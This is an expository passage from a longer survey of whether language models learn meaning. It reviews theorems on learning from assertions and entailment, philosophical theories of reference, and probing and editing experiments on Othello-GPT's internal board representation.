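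Bender and colleagues also say that a language model's text isn't grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. Their one-sentence argument is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine can't do so. This is reasonable as an argument about intent but much weaker as one about a model of the world, because a system can build a model of something that its data only reflects indirectly. Bender and colleagues did not look inside a language model to check whether it had done this, but other researchers later did.

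Most of the paper is about concerns that don't depend on the theory of meaning. It discusses the energy used in training, and cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It also argues that internet text overrepresents dominant and often abusive views, and that nobody is accountable for what a model writes. One of its examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. A system that understood every word could still use too much electricity or repeat prejudices, and a mistranslation could still get someone arrested.

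### Programs without outputs

Bender and Koller also gave a more precise version of their argument. They imagined training a language model on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The training data would include no compiler (the software that translates a program so that a computer can run it) and no sample inputs or outputs. They thought it would be unfair to expect the model to predict a new program's output, because nothing in the code shows how to execute it. In their parallel case for English, a model is trained on text and, separately, on photographs without captions, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

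The obvious objection is that real code does contain outputs. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether the rest works. A test might set `x = 3` and then state `assert x == 3`, which stops the program with an error if x is anything else. Programmers usually expect their assertions to pass, so a learner who saw enough of them could begin to work out what assigning a value to a variable does.

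Bender and Koller accepted that a learner might get Java's meaning from unit tests, but argued that the developer would have to equip it to recognize and interpret the tests, which would give it some grounding in addition to form. This argument seems weak when applied to a next-token predictor, which doesn't need anyone to point out the tests. A model predicting what comes after `assert x ==` will get a lower log loss if it works out the value of x. English contains something similar to assertions whenever people say what they believe to be true. If learning from assertions counts as grounding, then ordinary text contains grounding, and the remaining disagreement is over how much.

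### What a learner can get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* whether assertions give a learner enough information to learn meaning, even with unlimited data. They gave each expression a value that depends on its context, the text to its left and right. In a language of whole-number sums, the expression `2+6` in front of `+4` has the value 8. An expression that makes no sense in its context, such as a lone `+` at the start of a sum, gets a null value.

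The learner can query an assertion oracle, an imaginary source that makes no errors. Given two expressions and a context, the oracle returns whether the expressions have the same value in that context, but not what the value is. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues gave the learner far more help than real training provides in order to set an upper limit on what assertions in text could teach.

To pass, the learner must do the following:

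1. An emulator takes one expression at a time, asks the oracle a finite number of questions, and writes down a representation of the expression.
2. A comparer then receives the representations of two expressions and a context. It can ask no questions.
3. The comparer must say correctly whether the two expressions have the same value in that context.
4. The same emulator and comparer must succeed for every language in a given class, every context and every pair of expressions valid in it.

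Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues prove that this is possible for strongly transparent languages, where an expression has the same value wherever it validly occurs. The language of sums is an example. The emulator goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until the oracle confirms that one has the same value as the expression. It then outputs that string's position in the list.

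Suppose the list begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Given `2+2`, the emulator checks whether it equals each string in turn. The first match is `4`, the fifth string, so the emulator records its position, 5. It also records 5 for `1+3`, and it records 6 for `2+3`. The comparer only has to check whether two of these numbers match. The search always ends, because every expression at least equals itself.

The emulator tests each expression on its own. The result holds in every context only because the language is transparent, meaning that an expression's value never changes with context.

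The learner has now sorted every sum correctly without learning what any numeral stands for. In a second language, each numeral could stand for the negative of its usual number, so that `2` means minus two. `2+2` would still equal `4`, because minus two plus minus two is minus four. The oracle would give the same answers for both languages, and the emulator would write down the same numbers. "Emulating meaning" in this sense is recovering which expressions have equal values. A critic of language models can accept the proof and still say that relations among symbols don't settle what the symbols are about.

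Most useful languages aren't transparent. A variable called `x` can be 2 in one program and 3 in another, and "she" refers to different people in different conversations. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues construct a class of such languages for which no emulator can succeed. Each program defines a function `leq()`, which returns True if a number n is less than M, and then prints either `leq()` or the word `True`. Each program specifies its own n. M is fixed within each language, but the learner isn't told its value, and in one of the languages it is infinite.

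The learner has to find out when `leq()` equals `True`. Suppose it asks about n = 5, 100 and 1,000, and the oracle says yes each time:

| n | `leq()` if M is 1,001 | `leq()` if M is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | True |
| 100 | True | True |
| 1,000 | True | True |
| 1,001 | False | True |

The answers so far fit both languages, so the emulator writes down the same representations for both. The languages differ at n = 1,001, so the comparer must be wrong about one of them. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because M can always be set just above the largest n in any finite set of questions.

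Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues take this as support for Bender and Koller. They say they prove nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code. The result depends on a demanding standard of success, in which the learner may ask only finitely many questions and must then be right about infinitely many cases, without error. If n can't exceed a million, about twenty questions are enough, because the learner can keep halving the range in which M might lie. The researchers also acknowledge that people might count as understanding a language despite making occasional mistakes.

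A more basic difficulty with using the theorem against text is that it describes a limit on learning from any finite evidence, whether or not that evidence is text. A person who could run these programs and watch the screen would see True for 5, 100 and 1,000 and would know no more than the learner. The learner lacks the value of M, and neither assertions nor a finite number of observed outputs can establish that M is infinite. Text might even help here, since a programmer could write the value of M in a comment. The oracle cannot pass on that kind of information, and Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues accept that text may contain more than assertions.

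An appendix considers text by many writers who disagree, which is closer to what language models learn from. Suppose an oracle answers yes if at least one writer would treat two sentences as both true or both false. Writer one rejects both sentences, while writer two rejects the first and may or may not accept the second. The oracle answers yes either way because of writer one, so even unlimited questions can't reveal whether anybody accepts the second sentence. But this oracle reports only whether some writer would make an assertion, while a language model also learns how often people write things.

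### Entailment from an ideal predictor

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, used those frequencies to argue that a model can learn about meaning from text alone. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round. They proved that a perfect predictor's probabilities contain information about which sentences entail which others, if writers behave in certain ways.

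In the simplest case, speakers are sincere and choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to say x again:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

Here p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y. Suppose a third of speakers believe John has no cats, a third believe he has one and a third believe he has two. They can say only "none", "at least one" or "at least two". Speakers who believe he has two can choose between "at least one" and "at least two", while the others have only one sentence they believe to be true.

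| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| "at least two", then "at least one" | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| "at least two", then "at least two" | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| "at least one", then "at least two" | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| "at least one", then "at least one" | 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12 |

The first two probabilities are equal, so "at least two" entails "at least one". The last two differ, so "at least one" doesn't entail "at least two". Someone who knew no English could infer this from the probabilities. This works as long as the speakers say what they believe about John's cats, even if they are wrong.

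Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore prove a second version for speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people try to be informative without making too much effort. The probability that such a speaker produces a text z in a situation w is proportional to

exp(α × information(z, w) − cost(z))

where information is how much the text helps a listener identify the situation, cost might be its length, and α sets the weight of information against effort. For these speakers, with $ marking the end of the text:

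x entails y if and only if p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Each ratio compares saying y with stopping. If x entails y, the listener learns nothing new from hearing y after x, just as they learn nothing new from hearing y a second time. Each ratio then depends only on the effort of saying y, which is the same in both cases, so the ratios are equal.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen quote Bender and Koller's claim that the training task "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Their result answers this claim only if meaning includes relations such as entailment, and they say they have shown this in an "inferentialist sense". If "cat" meant dog throughout the language, "at least two cats" would still entail "at least one cat", so this entailment doesn't show what "cat" refers to.

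The result doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem either. The earlier learner had only a finite number of answers, while an ideal predictor has the exact probability of every possible text, which no real model has. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that a learner that counted sentences would need about 10¹⁰ of them, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to apply the test to four-word sentences. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many.

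A language model can do better than counting because it generalizes to sentences it has never seen. But the test relies on p(yy), the probability that somebody says the same thing twice in a row. People rarely do, so a model can estimate this probability badly with almost no effect on its log loss. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore doubted that the language models of 2022 would pass. They tried the test on an artificial language with three situations and seven utterances, using up to 10 million texts from simulated Gricean speakers. The test separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance. A small model that predicts each utterance from the previous two did better than raw counts from the same amount of text, so some ability to generalize helped.

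Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on neural language models and natural sentences. The test detected entailment well above chance, though not perfectly, across many datasets and models. But the version that worked was the reverse of the one the theory predicted. They attribute this to the assumption that people avoid redundancy. The 2022 paper had already noted that speakers repeat themselves somewhat in case a listener misunderstands, which its formula does not account for.

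The test succeeds only when reversed, which counts against the 2022 theory as an account of how people write. The reversal matters less for the dispute with Bender and Koller, because these models' probabilities for sentences still carry information about which sentences follow from which. Merrill, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models implicitly represent some aspects of meaning because doing so helps them predict what people write next.

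## From 2022: do a language model's words refer to anything?

Suppose a chatbot writes "Paris lies on the Rhine". Paris lies on the Seine, so the sentence seems false. But it can be false about Paris only if the chatbot's word "Paris" refers to the city. If the word refers to nothing, the chatbot has only produced a string that looks like a mistake about Paris.

The theorems about assertions and entailment concern only relations between expressions, so they don't settle whether a language model's words refer to anything. Since 2022, philosophers and cognitive scientists have addressed reference directly, mostly by asking what makes human words refer and whether language models have that too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense.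 Most of the philosophers ask the narrower question of whether the model's words refer, because a word might refer even if whatever produced it understands very little.

### Meaning from relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word can have a meaning without having a referent. The words "justice" and "wit" have no object you could point at. People understand the phrase "perpetual motion machine", though nobody could build one. Even "postage stamp", which does have referents, doesn't seem to get its meaning from them. People could accept a stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house for very large packages, even if they had never thought of such stamps. They know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that somebody delivers the letter.

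On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill apply it to language models as follows:

1. People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so the text contains traces of how those concepts relate to each other.
2. A learner can sometimes work back from traces to whatever produced them, as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement.
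3. A model that has recovered some of these relations has some of the meaning.
4. Whether a model has done so depends on how its internal states relate to each other, which nobody can read off from its architecture, training data or objective.

To support step 2, they cite the result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a dynamical system with many dimensions from a record of a single changing quantity. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about how little information a narrow channel can carry, but it doesn't show that text is rich enough to reveal human concepts.

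A model that links "Paris" to France, capital cities and the Seine would therefore have part of the concept, but might lack others, such as what the city looks like. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role. That is plausible for "justice" but less so for "Paris", since we use names mainly to pick things out.

It isn't clear that relations alone can do this. The mathematician Max Newman raised the general difficulty in 1928. If we write out everything a model has learned as a network of names joined by relations, we can assign any objects to the names, perhaps a teapot to "Paris" and a shoe to "the Seine". We can then stipulate that one object "lies on" another whenever the network joins their names that way. Every statement in the network is now true of these objects. The same structure fits any collection with enough objects, so structure alone can't show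 that the network is about France.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that we can't simply stipulate the relations in a language model. The closeness of two vectors is measured in a fixed way, and a model of the world has to include interpretable relations such as distance in space or being a kind of something. This rules out the teapot if the relation has to be real distance, but if it only has to be one that people recognize, then what the model represents again depends on a human interpreter.

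But the reply doesn't help with duplicates. If a distant planet were exactly like Earth, with its own Paris on its own Seine, the same network of relations would fit both cities equally well. This is a counterexample to Piantadosi and Hill's claim that having the right relations allows one to determine the reference. It doesn't undermine their main claim, that a model can learn much of what words mean from how people use them together.

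Conceptual role theory should do best with a word like "and", which doesn't refer to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, dispute even this case. A sentence of the form "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are true. A circuit in which a lamp lights only when two switches are both on has the same pattern, but the circuit doesn't mean anything. They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if it joins strings that already express claims, which they say a model's strings do not. This is a fair warning about reading meaning into small patterns, but it adds no independent support to the case against language models because it relies on their separate argument that models make no claims.

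### Meaning from the history of a word

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a duplicate planet, Twin Earth, to argue that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The liquid in Twin Earth's rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because each population had been using it for the liquid on its own planet.

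Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this tradition, known as externalism, to language models. They imagine a student, Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel was the one who proved this, so Luke's message is false. But it is still about Peano, even though Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen say the difference is that Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

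Putnam's example of elms and beeches shows that the same thing happens with ordinary nouns. Many English speakers can't tell the two trees apart and have no beliefs that distinguish them. If one of these speakers points at an elm and says "This is a beech", we would take her to have said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. Nothing she knows could explain this. Part of the explanation is the word's history in her community. Another part, according to Putnam, is that she defers to experts and uses "beech" for whatever tree they use it for.

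Mandelkern and Linzen accept that the form of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. But the strings in a model's training data have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories. If the model belongs to the community whose use of "Paris" goes back to the city, its word "Paris" refers to the city, and "Paris lies on the Rhine" is false in the same way as Luke's message. They make this claim only about the model's words and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

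Mandelkern and Linzen also leave open whether a model belongs to the community. In favour, they note that chatbots exchange text with people in ordinary ways. A community might also expect its members to draw certain inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, and language models are best at relations between words. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write "Get me out of here!" and, eventually, sentences about Peano. Most people would presumably count Izzy as a member of the community and accept that his words refer.

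Izzy is a good counterexample to the idea that reference requires having sensed the outside world. He is a weaker model for a chatbot, because he is a person and wants to get out. Readers may accept that his words refer because they assume he means something by them, but whether a chatbot means anything by its words is in dispute.

The strongest reason to doubt that a model's words refer comes from the externalist tradition. Saul Kripke, who developed the idea of chains of use leading back to a referent, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be minimal, since children refer to things without having thoughts about reference or communities. They think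 a model might be able to have an implicit intention of this kind, but they don't claim that any model does. Their argument therefore shows that a lack of experience doesn't rule out reference, but it leaves open whether models have the intention that Kripke requires.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever avoid this question by doing without intentions. They propose that a system's word can refer to the dominant causal source of the information associated with it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a famous boxer were the dominant source for the name "Muhammad", a model that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. Søgaard adds that if causal contact with text is enough for reference, then even a model that has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would qualify. We seem to need history to choose between duplicates, but these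 cases suggest that how a system uses a word must also matter.

### Meaning from what training selected

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, offer a theory that combines history with use. They start by separating five things that people call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory representations, such as an image of a dog |
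| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | A conversation partner's use of the same word |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding reaches the world. The others connect one representation to another, which leaves open how any of them comes to be about dogs. Drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science, Coelho Mollo and Millière set three conditions for an internal state to represent something:

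1. The state carries information about the thing through a chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. The system uses the state because it carries that information.
3. Carrying the information is the state's function, because evolution or learning preserved the state for doing so.

The third condition makes it possible for the state to be wrong. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because detecting edges was useful. When an optical illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there, they fail at their function and so misrepresent the scene. This could solve the difficulty with Harnad's 1990 proposal, which needed a reason to count a horse detector's response to a donkey as a mistake.

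A language model can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text. Human thought often depends on the same kind of connection. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think and talk about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training to supply the function. They imagine developers who ask judges to rank pairs of answers purely by factual accuracy and then adjust the model to make the more accurate answers more probable. This training favours internal states that help the model give true answers, so those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. A model that wrote "Paris lies on the Rhine" after such training would be misrepresenting Paris. The error would not show that the model lacked grounding, just as the illusion doesn't show that the cells in the visual cortex don't represent edges.

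The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, so it would be odd if a fairly marginal procedure determined whether its words have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate matters, since simple organisms have internal states that represent things, and a complicated system might do impressive things without such states.

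That reply seems right, but a harder problem remains. Judges reward the answers they believe to be true. If they all shared a misconception, training would favour states that reproduced it, so it isn't obvious why the function of those states is to track the facts and not the judges' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers have worried too much about exactly what a state represents, and that the worry is misguided once we treat these theories as scientific explanations. This is reasonable where opinion and fact agree, but the difference matters here because critics of language models are asking about the gap between the world and what people say about it.

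Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining alone. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model with limited capacity may predict text better by representing the situation than by memorizing descriptions. Their main evidence is a model that was trained on transcripts of the board game Othello and developed internal states that track the board. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, because most text lacks the fixed pieces and strict rules of a game.

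Whether pretraining meets the third condition depends on how closely the text follows the facts. The record of a legal game lists the moves that were actually made, so a state can predict it well by tracking the board. With "Paris", text and fact also mostly agree, since nearly everyone who writes about its river names the Seine. But when people commonly repeat a falsehood, log loss favours a state that tracks the falsehood. Pretraining could therefore give a state the function of tracking the world where text is reliable, but the case is much weaker elsewhere.

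Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of the theory's dependence on history. If an untrained model's random starting weights happened to be identical to those of a trained chatbot, the two would behave in the same way, but only the trained one's words would refer, because no training had given the other's states a function. Søgaard finds a similar case absurd. He imagines a pretrained model already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. If people then put copies of the original and the "fine-tuned" version online, only some of these identical files would count as understanding language.

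Søgaard aims this argument at the view that only chatbots' words refer, which he attributes to Coelho Mollo and Millière. In the revised version of their paper, they also allow some reference from pretraining, which narrows the difference between the copies. In any case, externalists who agree with Putnam about Twin Earth already accept that two people with matching beliefs can refer to different liquids, so they can't reject a theory just because it treats identical systems differently.

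### Meaning from intentions

The premises of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument are that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

They defend the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge what Sita said to be false, although it would be true on her listeners' interpretation. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant.

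They then extend the point to words that aren't obviously ambiguous. Any string could mean anything in some possible language, and only conventions connect it to one meaning. A speaker also has to connect with a particular set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. None of this has to be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and the concept that leads her to say "bat" determines which one she means.

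Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by arguing that a model loses information about meaning before it starts to compute. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, and "bat" has the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Since training rewards only the prediction of tokens, any implicit beliefs the model acquired would be about tokens. The same architecture can process images or proteins, so they conclude that a transformer can't know that its vectors encode language.

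The point about "bat" is true only of the vectors that enter the first layer. Attention then adds information from the context, so later vectors for "bat" can differ between a passage about caves and one about baseball. The argument from architecture shows only that an untrained transformer is not specialized for language, which leaves open what training adds.

A more basic problem is that the appeal to intentions depends on a theory of representation, so it can't replace one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to output behaviour. If a model had separate internal states for the animal and the equipment, and one of them caused it to write "bat", it would have something very like what determines Sita's meaning. They could reply that the model's states represent only patterns of tokens, but they would then need to explain why Sita's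 concept represents animals and the model's state doesn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions are one attempt at such an explanation.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain how meaningless text could be useful. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal that can. On their view, there is no fact about whether "bat" here refers to the animal or the club. The reader assumes it refers to the animal, because only that reading makes the answer relevant and because it is more likely to teach them something. In effect, the reader pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning" and think people can gain real knowledge from it. They contrast chatbot text with a photocopied book, which keeps its author's meaning because the machine preserves what she wrote, whereas a chatbot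 mostly produces new sentences that no author intended.

This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the sentence they arrive at is so often true. To be true that often, the chatbot's output has to depend reliably on facts about bats, if only through what people have written about them. Causal-historical and functional theories treat this dependence as a step towards reference, so they can more easily explain why the output is useful.

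### Harnad on words without senses

In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2024) extends his 1990 argument to chatbots. He still holds that definitions help only a learner who has already grounded some words through the senses, by learning through trial and error to recognize things and deal with them. On this view, a text-only model lacks both direct grounding and the indirect grounding that comes through words.

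Harnad and his colleagues have estimated how many words a person must learn by some means other than the dictionary. They treated a dictionary as a network, linking each defining word to the word it defines, and looked for the smallest set of words from which one could define all the rest. That set contained about 1,000 words. Many different sets of that size would work, and all lie within a core of about 10% of the dictionary. So someone who learned the right thousand words through the senses could, in principle, learn the others by reading. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any person could read, but in Harnad's view it had no such set of words learned through the senses, so it could not learn from that text what the other words mean.

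He accepts that a chatbot, like a textbook, can ground new words for its users, because they already know what the words in its explanations refer to. But he calls the chatbot's words "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its training data. Mandelkern and Linzen describe almost the same dependence on other people and see it as a way for words to refer. They disagree with him about whether a system's own words can refer entirely through other people.

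Coelho Mollo and Millière object that adding senses doesn't solve the problem by itself. The model CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, but they doubt that this gives its states any function beyond the matching. SayCan uses a language model to turn spoken instructions into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures don't change the language model, so the robot's body adds nothing to the model's grounding. They contrast SayCan with RT-2, which was trained to map images and instructions to actions that achieve physical goals. They think such training could strengthen RT-2's grounding.

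Harnad can answer part of this objection, because he wants more than stored images. A robot that learned by trial and error to recognize things and deal with them would get feedback from those things, and that feedback could supply the function that CLIP lacks. The two accounts are therefore fairly close on robots, but they disagree about text-only models. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow the feedback to come from human judges, while Harnad would say that the model still has only words.

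### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard draws much the same line as Millière and Buckner, between what he calls inferential and referential semantics, and finds five positions in the literature:

- Models have neither kind. He attributes this to Searle and to Bender and Koller.
- Models have inferential semantics only. He places Piantadosi and Hill here.
- Models have both, and their words refer because their internal structure matches the structure of the world.
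- Models have both, and their words refer because the models are part of chains of communication. This is how he classifies Mandelkern and Linzen.
- All models can have inferential semantics, but only chatbots' words refer, because people gave the chatbots feedback.

Søgaard defends a sixth position, that ordinary language models and chatbots alike have both kinds, and that reference depends on internal structure as well as outside causes. He thinks internal structure naturally fixes what colour words refer to, while chains of communication suit names better.

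To show that outside causes are not enough, he imagines two models that learn from the same text but start with different random weights. Both correctly complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has linked slamming with doors and the other because it has linked Benny with doors. They have the same history with text, but the first seems to understand the sentence better.

His evidence that internal structure contributes to reference is that researchers can align the word vectors of two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without using any translations. They have found similar matches between language models and image models. Søgaard claims only that these findings support "weak" reference, which is reference to some representation of the world, and not "strong" reference, which would be to the world itself. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, weak reference is one more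 connection between representations. The better reason to take a mixed position is that words differ, and it would be surprising if "and", "red" and "Paris" all got their meanings in the same way.

### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

These are the verdicts on the word "Paris" when a chatbot writes "Paris lies on the Rhine":

| Account | Does "Paris" refer to the city? | What the answer depends on |
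|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | The word has meaning, and it refers as far as its relations single out the city | Whether the model's internal states relate to each other as people's concepts do |
| Causal history (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Yes, if the model belongs to the speech community, and the sentence is then false | What membership requires, perhaps an implicit intention |
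| Function (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Yes, if training for accuracy shaped the state behind the word; perhaps after pretraining alone | Why training preserved that state |
| Intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | No, and the sentence is neither true nor false until a reader interprets it | Whether the model has concepts that guide its choice of words |
| Senses (Harnad) | Not for a text-only model, though it does for the reader | Whether the system can recognize and deal with things |
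| Mixed (Søgaard) | Yes, mainly through the chain of people who have used the name | Both the model's history and its internal structure |

Researchers can investigate several of the conditions in the last column. They can check whether a model has different internal states for the two kinds of bat, then edit one of those states to see whether the output changes as expected. They can also test, on topics where people often write something false, whether a state follows the facts or the falsehood, before and after post-training. If models had no such states, Piantadosi and Hill would lose much of their case, as would Coelho Mollo and Millière. If the states existed and guided the choice of words, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise would be much harder to defend.

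Other disagreements would remain whatever researchers found. Suppose they found a state in a model that distinguished the French capital from Paris, Texas, encoded the capital's location and caused the model to write its name. Harnad could still say that a text-only model had merely connected words with other words, and Mandelkern and Linzen could still ask whether the state amounted to an intention to use "Paris" as other people do.

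A model whose starting weights happened to match those of a trained model would pass every test the trained one passed, because the two would be identical. No experiment on them could therefore show whether a word's history matters to its meaning. Whether it does depends on what a theory of meaning is supposed to explain. The internal structure, which both models share, is enough to explain why a model answers questions about Paris correctly. But only the history can explain why a sentence is about our Paris and not a perfect duplicate on another planet.

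## From 2022: board positions inside models trained on game moves

Board games let researchers check a model's internal states against a complete set of facts. The list of moves determines what is on every square, so a short program can work out the true position at any point in a game. Researchers can train a model only on lists of moves, then test whether its activations encode the board, which never appears in the training data. For a subject like Paris, nobody has a complete list of facts to check against or knows how many of them the training text reveals.

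Othello suits this purpose because its rules are simple but it has far too many possible games for a model to memorize. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, and the same disc may change colour many times. The record of a game lists only the squares the players chose, such as D6. It doesn't show colours, captures or which squares are neighbours.

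### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has 8 layers, activation vectors of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. After training, the move it rated most likely in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

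To check whether the model was repeating memorized games, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on games it had never encountered was only 0.02%.

They then looked for the board with probes. For each square, a probe takes the model's activation vector after a move and estimates whether the square is black, white or empty. Researchers train the probe on games where they know the answer and test it on others. The simplest kind is linear, and computes a score for each answer as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers:

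scores = W x

Here x is the activation vector and W is a 3 × 512 table of weights. A nonlinear probe passes the activations through a small network first, so it can combine them in more complicated ways.

The linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained copy of the model. The best nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7%, compared with at least 25% on the untrained copy.

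### What a probe can show

The nonlinear probe may have succeeded because the model computes the board position, or because the model's activations record only the moves and the probe learned to compute the position from them. The moves determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could recover it from any activations that preserve the list of moves.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Their probes read parts of speech from an earlier language model. They also gave every word a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorization. A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random labels. A nonlinear probe did about as well on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but also got 92.8% of the random labels, so its part-of-speech score is much weaker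 evidence about the language model.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that this one is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the context, but its random label is always the same. Researchers have since adapted the controls to their own problems. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might have scored well just by detecting how far a model had got through a chain of reasoning. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same point in the chain. All 50 of their main probes did better with the real labels.

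The untrained copy of Othello-GPT, a different kind of control, shows that the nonlinear probe can't compute the board from whatever record of the moves survives in a random network. But training might just have made that record easier for the probe to use. And even if the trained model does represent the board, its predictions might not depend on that representation.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations while the model was running:

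1. They gave the model a partial game and stopped at a middle layer.
2. They chose a disc, say a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported that it was black.
3. They ran the next layer. It partly undid the change, because it also used information from earlier positions that they hadn't edited, so they repeated the edit after each remaining layer.
4. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, they took the model's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal ones it included and the legal ones it missed.

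With the edit, the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.68 without it. The researchers then repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

The impossible boards are the best evidence in the study. The model can't have been recalling similar games, because no game leads to these positions. The result is also hard to explain if the activations hold only a record of moves, since no legal record corresponds to the edited board. The model's predictions seem to depend on something that works like a board, with squares that researchers can change one at a time.

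### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes could read the board accurately with different labels. They trained linear probes on the same model to report whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, while their linear probes for black and white classified only about 75% correctly.

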